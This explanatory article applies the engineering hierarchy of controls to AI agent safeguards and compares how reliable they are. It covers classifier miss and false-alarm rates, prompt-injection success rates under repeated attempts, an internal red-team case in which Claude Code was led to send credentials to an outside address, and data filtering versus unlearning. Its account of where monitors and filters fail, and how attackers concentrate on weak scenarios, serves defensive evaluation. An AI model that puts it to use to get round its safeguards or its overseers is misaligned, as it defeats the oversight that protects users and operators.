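# How Reliable the Safeguards on Deployed AI Agents Are, Compared

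## How safety engineering ranks safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a browser, a company's software or a shell (the command line from which a computer runs programs). It can delete files, send messages or spend money, and it may do so wrongly because it made an error or because an attacker steered it. The organisations that build and run agents therefore use safeguards, which are measures that make harm from an agent less likely or less severe. A company might withhold a password from the agent, run it on a sealed-off computer, have a filter check its actions, or write a policy that forbids certain uses. It may well do all of these, but it still has to decide which to trust most and why.

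Engineers rank safeguards for machines, chemical plants and workplaces using the hierarchy of controls, an order of preference that runs from removing a hazard (a potential source of harm) down to rules and protective equipment. An inherent safeguard removes or reduces the hazard through the design itself, for example by not giving an AI agent a credential. An added control leaves the hazard in place and is meant to contain, block or detect it. Engineers who follow the hierarchy choose an inherent safeguard wherever one is feasible.

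### Five levels and three steps

The best-known version comes from NIOSH, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Its parent agency, the CDC, in *Hierarchy of Controls*, lists five levels in order of general effectiveness:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for example by ending the use of a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the source with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink for solvent-based ink.
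3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from the worker by means of barriers, ventilation or changes to the equipment.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on who may enter a dangerous area.
5. Personal protective equipment (PPE) is what the worker wears: gloves, hard hats, respirators.

Product designers use a shorter list. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), sets out three steps for reducing risk, for use by drafters of international safety standards. The first is inherently safe design, which the guide defines as changing a product's design or operating characteristics to eliminate hazards or reduce risks. The second is guards and protective devices, used where design cannot reasonably do enough. The last is information for the end user, which a manufacturer may not substitute for the other two.

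In *Inherently Safer Design*, Hendershot (2004) used a lawn mower as an example. He identified the hazard as the sharp blade turning at high speed and sorted the possible responses into four strategies: inherent, passive, active and procedural. The table shows how his examples correspond to the other two schemes, with a row added at the top for elimination.

| Measure | CDC's level | ISO/IEC's step | Hendershot's strategy |
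|---|---|---|---|
| Ground cover that nobody has to mow | Elimination | Inherently safe design | Inherent |
| String trimmer in place of the blade | Substitution | Inherently safe design | Inherent |
| Deck that encloses the blade | Engineering control | Guard | Passive |
| "Dead man" switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go | Engineering control | Protective device | Active |
| Training and a manual | Administrative control | Information for use | Procedural |
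| Steel-toed shoes and safety glasses | PPE | Additional measure during use | Procedural |

Hendershot's scheme divides engineering controls into passive and active devices, a distinction that matters for software. A passive device has no sensing element and no moving parts, and works just by being there. His example is a vessel built to withstand 200 pounds per square inch, holding a reaction that could generate at most 120. The vessel can contain a runaway reaction without anything having to detect it. An active device has to detect a dangerous state and then respond to it. A switch that prevents a storage tank from overflowing has to sense the rising level before it can shut the feed valve and stop the pump, so the tank is unprotected if the sensor misses the rise.

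### What you don't have, can't leak

The top of the hierarchy owes much to Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, who first set out the idea of inherently safer design in 1978. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* quotes his description of it as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment". His maxim was "what you don't have, can't leak". Two disasters strengthened the case for this approach. Kletz recalled in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the 1974 Flixborough explosion began with a leak from a plant that held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid because most of the raw material passed through unconverted and had to be recycled. The chemical that leaked at Bhopal ten years later was a toxic intermediate that was convenient but not essential to store. Many companies cut their stocks of such intermediates afterwards.

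He called his strategies intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. According to Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety*, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, later reworded them more plainly as minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimising means keeping less of the dangerous thing. Hendershot described a European company that replaced its store of many tons of phosgene, a poisonous gas, with equipment that made phosgene on demand and fed it straight into the next process. Substitution is also on the CDC's list. A swimming pool, for example, can use a solid chlorinating agent instead of cylinders of chlorine gas. Moderating means handling the same substance in a milder form. A plant that switched from pure ammonia to a 28 per cent solution in water cut the distance a hazardous cloud could travel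 by a factor of up to ten. Kletz's example of simplifying was a pair of valves on different floors, which needed two people to work them. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance that the two people would misunderstand each other.

Kletz defined inherent safety strictly. A water spray against fire is active, because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Only a material that does not burn is inherently safe, because it removes the possibility of fire. Even a simple, solid safeguard that is always on can therefore be an added control.

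### The reasons for the order, and the evidence

ISO/IEC's reason for the order is that safety built into the product tends to last, while even good guards "can fail or be violated" and users may ignore the manual. The CDC's reason is that the upper three levels work without much human interaction, while administrative controls and PPE require continuous effort from workers and their supervisors.

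Studies show that workers commonly defeat machine guards. The German Social Accident Insurance, DGUV, cites a 2006 study that found workers had bypassed over a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines. Its research institute later surveyed 840 safety specialists in companies. EUROGIP's *Germany* reports that the survey found more than a quarter of machines tampered with and some 10,000 injuries a year. The two studies do not establish a trend, because the later figures rely on specialists' answers to a questionnaire and count machines rather than safeguards.

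People usually bypass safeguards for convenience. In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”* describes chain saws sold in the 1980s with a guard on the tip of the bar to stop the saw from kicking back into the user's face. Users had to take the guard off to make certain cuts, and often did not bother to put it back. According to the CDC, a good engineering control should be part of the original equipment, should be impossible for users to modify, and should not make the work harder.

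*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review by Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), is the broadest test of the ranking, covering 100 studies of 120 interventions. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, especially when they did not depend on a "decision-to-use" at the workplace. Training was ineffective without other efforts. Legislation and its enforcement also helped, with smaller effects that could still add up across a large population.

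The review supports the view that controls at the top of the hierarchy are more effective than those at the bottom. It provides less evidence about the order of the upper levels, because Dyreborg and colleagues counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls and so did not compare them with guards. They rated only about a third of the studies as high quality, and their literature search ended in July 2015.

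The case for the upper levels of the hierarchy rests mainly on argument, though the argument is strong, since an absent hazard cannot cause harm whatever people forget or dismantle. Ralph Barnett, an early proponent of the hierarchy, conceded in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus, not research" and that numerous counterexamples disprove its general validity. In Compliance Magazine, which quotes him, describes a possible counterexample. Electricity companies place transformers in locked boxes in gardens and car parks, and in the 1970s small children crawled into boxes that someone had left unlocked. The manufacturers could not design out the high voltage, so they made entry harder and added a label drawn to frighten children. The practitioner who wrote the article knows of no child hurt by a box with the label, but this is one person's recollection, and the better locks may be part of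 the reason. Hendershot wrote that his order of reliability holds "usually (but not always)", and Occupational Health & Safety's *The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls* adds that a well-designed administrative control is often better than a poorly designed engineering one. A safeguard's rank is therefore a starting presumption about how far to rely on it, which measuring the particular device can overturn.

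### Substitutes that bring new hazards

Even the argument for the top rungs holds only for one hazard at a time. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide and other substances that were toxic, flammable or corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons, which removed those dangers but turned out to damage the environment. Hendershot, who tells this history, also describes a flammable, toxic solvent that engineers can replace with carbon dioxide, but only by running the process at high temperature and pressure. He concludes that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that designers have to evaluate it again for each of the others.

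Added controls can also create hazards. The first car air bags sometimes injured or killed small people in collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them seriously. Later versions inflate with less energy. ISO/IEC warn designers not to reduce one risk in a way that creates a new, intolerable one, and the CDC asks employers to compare a substitute's new risks with the original risks before adopting it.

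The hierarchy also does not specify how much protection is enough. For ISO/IEC, that depends on what risk is tolerable, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the same approach to AI agents, noting that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments and that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor.

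### A first ranking for AI agents

Researchers and lawmakers have already applied this scheme to AI. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) proposed that an inherently safe learned model is one that people can interpret and that uses only features with a causal link to the outcome. Its examples included surgical robots, self-driving cars, parole decisions and spam filters. The EU's AI Act has since adopted the three steps. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and then provide information and, where appropriate, training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also builds on Guide 51, but it sorts measures by where they apply (to the data, the model,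 the system or the wider ecosystem) rather than by how dependable they are.

Five kinds of safeguard are in common use on agents.

- **Limits on capabilities and permissions.** A capability limit bounds what the model itself is able to do. A permission limit bounds the tools, data, credentials and authority that the agent receives.
- **Sandboxes.** A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that bounds what the agent's code can read, change and contact.
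- **Classifiers.** A classifier is an automated filter, usually a learned model, that judges a text or an action and can block it before it takes effect.
- **Monitoring.** People or other models observe the agent's actions, logs or reasoning, with an alarm and a response if something looks wrong.
- **Usage policies.** These are written rules on what people may do with a system, which the provider enforces by sanctions such as closing an account.

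By analogy with the mower, the safeguards on AI agents rank in the following order. This ranking is a hypothesis, and an obvious objection is that an agent may search for gaps in its safeguards, while a mower blade does not.

| Safeguard on the agent | Nearest counterpart on the mower | Provisional rank |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | String trimmer in place of the blade | Inherent |
| Permission limit | Smaller, slower blade | Inherent |
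| Sandbox | Deck | Passive |
| Classifier | Dead man's switch | Active |
| Monitoring | Supervisor who watches the operator | Active or procedural |
| Usage policy | Manual and training | Procedural |

Several of these placements are doubtful. A capability limit belongs at the top only if the model lacks the capability. A developer can keep a dangerous skill out of a model or train the model to refuse requests for it, and the two can look alike from outside. A model trained to refuse may still have the skill, in which case the refusal is an added control inside the model.

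Permission limits divide similarly. Kletz's maxim applies directly to a credential the agent does not hold, since the agent cannot misuse it or pass it on. If the agent has broad access and software checks each request against a list, the hazard remains and the check is a guard. The CDC classes limits on access to dangerous areas as administrative, near the bottom of its ranking, presumably because a rule about who may enter works only if workers follow it. Permission limits on agents deserve a higher place because software can block an agent's request without the agent's cooperation. They are also specific to a hazard, as Hendershot's rule would predict. An agent with no means of payment cannot waste money, but it can still leak the files it reads.

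Like the pressure vessel, a sandbox does not need to recognise an attack to contain it. It is seldom wholly passive, though, because most agents need some contact with the outside. A sandbox therefore often comes with egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent that limits which outside services the agent can send data to. Egress control is active, since it has to examine each connection and allow or block it. A sandbox can also fail in the same way as Kletz's fire insulation, when an administrator loosens a setting for one job and forgets to tighten it again.

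A classifier can act as a guard or a warning, depending on what its output triggers. A classifier that blocks actions before they take effect resembles a light barrier, which shuts a machine down when something crosses the beam. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the light barrier as an example of a technical protection mechanism. If the classifier only flags something for a person to review, it is a warning, and Occupational Health & Safety notes that one American standard places warnings at their own level between engineering and administrative controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis, lists the two functions separately, as a safety classifier that may block individual actions and a second-stage filter that surfaces cases for human audit. Even a blocking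 classifier is an imperfect match for a light barrier, because it has to judge what a text or an action means, and learned models misclassify far more often than the strictest machinery standards would allow a safety function to fail.

Monitoring spans more of the ranking than any other safeguard. A monitor that halts the agent automatically is an active device, while one that alerts a staff member is largely procedural because it depends on that person's attention and judgement. The same hazard analysis includes an offline monitor that reads records of agents' past actions. This monitor cannot prevent the actions it discovers and can at best limit the damage, so it belongs among what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls recovery controls.

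Usage policies are the easiest to rank. They are information for use with a penalty attached, and they restrain only people who read them and fear the penalty. A written instruction to the agent, such as an order to leave a certain database alone, arguably belongs at the same level, because it works only if the agent complies. None of the five kinds of safeguard corresponds to protective equipment. The closest equivalent is a precaution taken by whoever might be harmed, such as backing up files that an agent might delete.

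The highest-ranked safeguards make a system less useful. Adler and Klaes observe that inherently safe design suits an autonomous system only if it does not overly limit what the system can usefully do, and that very often it does. A robot arm with a permanently weak and slow grip is safe beside people but does its job poorly. Slowing the arm only when somebody is near preserves its performance, but safety then depends on detecting the person. Similarly, an agent with no access to email cannot leak anything by email, but it also cannot answer messages. Developers appear to use safeguards from several levels of the ranking. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, 9 of 35 participants controlled which data and tools their agents could reach, and 14 had added checks on whether the agent had done its task correctly.

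## How the reliability of a safeguard is measured

Two safeguards on the same level of the hierarchy can differ greatly in how often they fail, so engineers measure the reliability of each one. Reliability is the probability that a safeguard does its job when needed, under stated conditions. Engineers usually quote the probability of failure on demand instead, which is the share of demands on which the safeguard fails. A demand is an event the safeguard exists to handle, such as excess pressure in a boiler or an agent's attempt to delete a company's database. A relief valve that sticks once in every hundred times the pressure gets too high has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01.

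In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) convert a success probability p into "nines of reliability". The number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90 per cent is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. Each additional nine means a failure rate ten times lower.

### Crediting a layer of protection

Process industries such as oil refining use layer of protection analysis. An analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often the event that starts it occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the safeguard's probability of failure on demand. Suppose a faulty controller overfills a tank once every ten years, and a separate overflow switch fails one time in a hundred when it is needed. The tank then spills about once in 1,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year). If the company tolerates a spill only once in 10,000 years, it needs to make spills ten times rarer.

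The analyst gives the switch this credit only if it is independent of whatever started the event. A switch that uses the controller's sensor gets no credit, because one broken sensor would both overfill the tank and disable the switch. The company also has to be able to test the switch. By convention, a safeguard that cuts the frequency less than tenfold does not count as a layer.

Safety standards group protective functions that run on electronics or software into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01 per demand, and each level above it is ten times stricter. Adler and Klaes give the target for SIL 4, the highest level, as 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. They put the misclassification rate of learned models on common tasks between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻³, which corresponds to SIL 1 and SIL 2. These probability bands apply to safeguards that face a demand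 about once a year or less. For safeguards that face more frequent demands, the standards limit dangerous failures per hour instead, and a filter on a popular AI agent may face thousands of demands a day.

Adler and Klaes also point out a deeper problem with the comparison, which is that the standards apply these probabilities only to random hardware faults. The standards treat every software fault as systematic, meaning that it is present in every copy from the start and appears whenever the same conditions recur. For software, they prescribe development methods but set no target failure rate. A percentage for a learned classifier is therefore a score on a particular set of test cases, and it predicts failures in use only to the extent that the cases in use resemble the test cases.

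### Counting attacks, misses and false alarms

Researchers who test AI agents usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets after a stated number of attempts, in which an attacker gets the harmful result. This figure can vary greatly depending on what the successes are divided by. In March and April 2025 Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, held a public competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make agents break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 per cent. The average success rate was 12.7 per cent when counted by user session. The rate was 100 per cent when counted by type of harmful behaviour, because attackers got every model to show every behaviour they targeted.

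A filter that judges an agent's actions has two error rates. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions the filter lets through, which is also its probability of failure on demand. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions the filter blocks or flags.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured both rates for auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier reviews commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17 per cent of harmful actions and blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. Its quick first pass, used alone, missed 6.6 per cent of harmful actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Adding the second pass therefore cut false alarms about twentyfold but let more than twice as many harmful actions through.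 The two rates need to be read together, because a classifier could avoid missing any harmful action by blocking every action.

The 17 per cent miss rate is based on only 52 real actions, about nine of which the safeguard missed, while the false alarm rate is based on 10,000. With so few cases, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Such cases are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice and label it. The count excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

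The miss rate also depends on the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports further results, some for later versions of the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of an action unclear. Its figures below come from besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

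| Harmful actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study of human reviewers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the filter | Not published | 7% |
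| Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic warns that the 7 per cent is not the miss rate on real traffic, and the 81 per cent is not either. The 81 per cent includes file edits that never reached the classifier, though the miss rate was still 70 per cent among the actions that did. A buyer who asks for this filter's miss rate could truthfully be given any of the five figures.

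### A hundred attempts at 0.1 per cent

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a success rate of 0.1 per cent and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

In a prompt injection attack, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads redirects what it does. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.7 against such attacks with a benchmark built from its competition. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks succeeded on roughly 0.1 per cent of single attempts and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure is well below the roughly 9.5 per cent expected if each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success.

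Rounding could account for the whole gap. A true rate of 0.06 per cent rounds to 0.1 per cent, and the formula gives 5.8 per cent when it uses the unrounded rate.

Differences between scenarios also lower the figure. The benchmark covers 19 scenarios, according to the system card, or safety document, for Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model. If the safeguard fails on 1.9 per cent of attempts in one scenario and never fails in the other 18, the average failure rate per attempt is 0.1 per cent. After 100 attempts in each scenario, the probability of at least one failure is 85 per cent in the weak scenario and 4.5 per cent on average across all 19. For any given average rate per attempt, the formula gives the highest possible result, which occurs only when all scenarios are equally weak.

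A test in the same system card shows this effect. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks that Opus 4.7 carried out on a computer screen, and 0.46 per cent of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success on about 60 per cent of the tasks, but the attacker succeeded on only one of the 14. All of the successes, about 13 in 2,800 attempts, therefore came from that task, on which roughly one attempt in 15 worked.

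The benchmark's attacks were "adaptive" only in a limited sense. People had refined them against earlier models, and Gray Swan picked those that worked on several of those models, but nobody adjusted them in response to what Opus 4.7 did. An attacker who learns from each refusal improves, so the success rate on first attempts can understate the rate on later ones. When Gray Swan's automated attacker could not break Anthropic's latest models at coding tasks, Gray Swan trained a stronger version. It succeeded against Opus 4.7 on 2.34 per cent of single attempts and broke 60 per cent of the scenarios within 200 attempts. These tasks differed from the benchmark's, but the contrast suggests that a low success rate can be due in large part to the attacker's limitations.

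Anthropic has since retired the older benchmark because its models had almost stopped failing it. The system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives success rates on the replacement of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts.

### Ten risky actions, and one in ten thousand

The same formula applies to a filter's misses. If a filter lets 17 per cent of risky actions through and its misses are independent, the chance that it stops all of ten risky actions is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one gets through is about 84 per cent, and it rises with the number of risky actions in a job.

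It is again doubtful that the misses are independent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. If ten actions follow from one vague instruction, the classifier may make the same mistake on all of them. In the extreme case it either stops all ten or lets all ten through, so the chance of a failure is 17 per cent, but each failure lets through ten actions instead of one.

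False alarms depend on how rare harm is. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the filter catches 83 per cent of harmful actions and flags 0.4 per cent of benign ones. Out of 10,000 actions it flags:

- 0.83 harmful actions on average (1 × 0.83)
- 40 benign actions (9,999 × 0.004)

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the filter raises about 40.8 flags per 10,000 actions, of which only 0.83, or 2 per cent, are real. Benign actions outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate on them produces far more false alarms than true detections. If one action in 100 were harmful, about two-thirds of the same filter's flags would be real. At one in 10,000, the quick first pass alone would raise some 850 false alarms for every harmful action.

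How much false alarms matter depends on who handles the flags. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, in which the agent looks for another way to do the job. If every flag went to a person, 49 out of 50 would waste that person's time. Alderson, a software blogger, observes that people stop believing an alarm that is false nine times out of ten.

### Why a valve is easier to rate

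Engineers can predict how often a valve will fail because the causes, such as corrosion and wear, are unrelated to when excess pressure occurs, and the pressure does not change in response to which valves open. If a valve develops hidden faults at a constant rate λ and a technician tests it at intervals of T, its average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2, since a fault goes undetected for half an interval on average. For a valve with a 2 per cent chance of a hidden fault each year and an annual test, this probability is 0.01. Testing twice as often halves it.

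The average attack success rate across the 14 computer tasks was 0.46 per cent, but it didn't reflect an attacker's chances on any individual task. On 13 of them, all 200 attempts failed, while on the remaining one an attacker could expect to succeed within about 15 attempts. Anyone who discovers the weak task will concentrate on it, which makes the average irrelevant.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an exercise in which its own staff played the attackers. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that led it to send secret credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the attack 25 times and it worked 24 times, so the probability of failure on demand for that attack was 96 per cent. Opus 4.7's rate of 0.1 per cent is consistent with this result because the benchmark covers instructions hidden in outside material, whereas these instructions came from the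 user.

Calculations that assume failures are random are easier to defend for an agent's honest mistakes than for attacks, because mistakes are not aimed at the filter's weak spots. But mistakes also cluster, as the misread consent in auto mode shows. An average is useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard on the same test, but a company that wants to know how badly a safeguard can fail needs the failure rate in the worst scenario and after many attempts.

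### The dispute over partial fixes

Boris Cherny of Anthropic claimed in 2026 that the company had "largely solved" prompt injection in practice, citing the chart on which attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2 per cent of the time. Alderson objected that in security, a fix for a known weakness has to work every time, though he grants that no system as a whole is perfectly secure. His example was SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a command to a database. Programmers have long known how to prevent it, and he wrote that nobody would accept a fix that worked 99.99 per cent of the time, because "that isn't a fix, it's a vulnerability with extra steps".

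The repeated-attempt formula supports Alderson's argument when attempts are easy to repeat. If a fix works 99.99 per cent of the time, a program that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Alderson also points to an attack on a widely used encryption standard. The attack needed hundreds of millions of measurements to recover a key, but manufacturers still changed their hardware.

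Anthropic's reply is that real attackers seldom get so many attempts. Its tests let the attacker practise on the very scenarios it will face, whereas an outsider does not know the details of the target, and each further attempt raises the risk of detection. The effect of detection can be large. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt leads the defender to shut the attacker out with probability d. However patient the attacker is, the overall chance of success is then

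p / (p + d − pd)

With p at 0.1 per cent and d at 10 per cent, that is about 1 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when there is no detection. A safeguard that usually works is therefore far more effective when someone responds to the failed attempts. Claude Code, for example, returns to asking the user for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row. If an agent makes only risky attempts, the chance that one gets through before the user is asked is 1 − 0.83³, or 43 per cent, about half the figure for ten attempts.

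Attackers do not always need repeated attempts, because, as Anthropic notes, a single malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of following the instruction, the attacker can expect ten successes, and no victim sees a suspicious series of failures.

The value of a partial safeguard also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls a 17 per cent miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every command. Such careful review may be rare. In Anthropic's later study, paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them.

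Both sides have a point because they are considering different harms. Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that some level of reliability is good enough in many settings, but not where a single failure would be permanent. A shop whose agent can issue small refunds could absorb the losses from a 0.1 per cent failure rate, provided it limits the number of attempts. The same rate would be too high for a safeguard meant to stop the agent from deleting the only copy of the shop's accounts.

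## Removing dangerous capabilities from the model

Repeated attempts can defeat a safeguard that usually works, but they fail if the agent cannot do the harmful thing at all. Limiting an AI agent's capabilities is therefore the closest equivalent to eliminating a hazard. A developer can do this by keeping dangerous material out of the model's training data, training the finished model to forget it, or deploying a weaker model.

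### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, but mostly draws on abilities from pretraining. Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining starts.

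O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works by training several models from scratch while trying to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. As a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, the researchers used a public test on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering.

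Their filter began with a list of keywords taken from about 24,000 documents on these subjects. The strict version discarded every document containing at least two keywords, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of those in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase, which cut the share removed there to about 5 per cent. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

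When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology. They then tried to undo the filtering by training the models further (fine-tuning) on the kind of text they had left out. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps at most.

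The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attack ran for about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect the text needed for an attack to be harder to obtain than the computing power. The datasets and tests they borrowed cost over $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise.

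Filtering training data more finely can remove more of a model's unwanted ability with less harm to its other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless article may contain one dangerous passage. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

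Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the leading commercial models are far larger. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The filter also has to be accurate, because filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added even a few errors. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens.

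Developers disclose little about how they filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, but leaves filters for specific harms to future training.

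### Training a model to forget

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, and it takes far less compute than pretraining again. One common method reverses the usual training on the unwanted text, making the model less likely to produce it. Another, called RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject while preserving those of everything else.

Knowledge removed by unlearning often returns when the model is trained further. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, found that training on harmless text partly reversed the unlearning, even when the text did not contain the answers. The effect was stronger when the text overlapped more with the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that syntax is a hidden cause of such failures. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*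 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even training on unrelated tasks can reverse unlearning, and proposes a more resilient method. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore restore a dangerous ability by accident.

Two direct comparisons favour filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models did not gain the missing knowledge, but the training soon defeated circuit breaking, a method related to RMU. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed to match an unfiltered one. Their largest model needed 13 times as much after token filtering as after RMU.

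This is probably because fine-tuning tends to suppress an ability instead of removing it. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote describes the result as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model. Unlearning through fine-tuning is therefore an added control, like training a model to refuse.

Newer unlearning methods last longer. The method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) kept accuracy on the forgotten facts at 3 per cent after further training, compared with 23 per cent for RMU. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on two of five forgotten topics. Accuracy on the other three was 5 per cent after 200 steps and 15 per cent after 1,000. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than the methods it was compared with, though not as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data. Unlearning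 may eventually match filtering, but for now a buyer should assume that someone with access to the model's parameters can reverse its effects.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering training data is suited to removing precise technical knowledge but works poorly on simple tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained after filtering toxic and other harmful content out of the data. These models did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data, and prompts alone could still draw out harmful answers.

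O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can find and remove nearly all of it. Being abusive requires no special facts, and a model can work out how to do it from ordinary language. Two other groups had suggested that a model needs to see bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it, which may be true of toxicity but did not hold for medicine. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model that had never seen medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. They think the filtered model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar.

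This limits what filtering can do for agents, because much of the harm they cause requires only ordinary skills. In the exercise where Claude Code sent secret credentials to an outside address, it had to read a file and make a web request, and a coding agent that could do neither would be useless. Deleting the wrong database also takes only ordinary skills. Rathi and Radford suspect that filtering could also make a model less able to scheme against its developers, for example by removing text about how monitoring works, but they have not tested this.

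### Weaker models, and withholding a strong one

Only an organisation that trains models can filter their training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, notes that filtering takes large datasets, a great deal of computing power and access to the training process. A company that rents its model can still choose a less capable one. For example, an agent that sorts invoices does not need to be able to find security flaws in an operating system.

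A weaker model can introduce other hazards. Anthropic observes that less capable models are more likely to misread a situation and make obvious errors, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. A company that used a weaker model to handle invoices would face less risk of the model getting around its restrictions, but more risk of a wrong payment.

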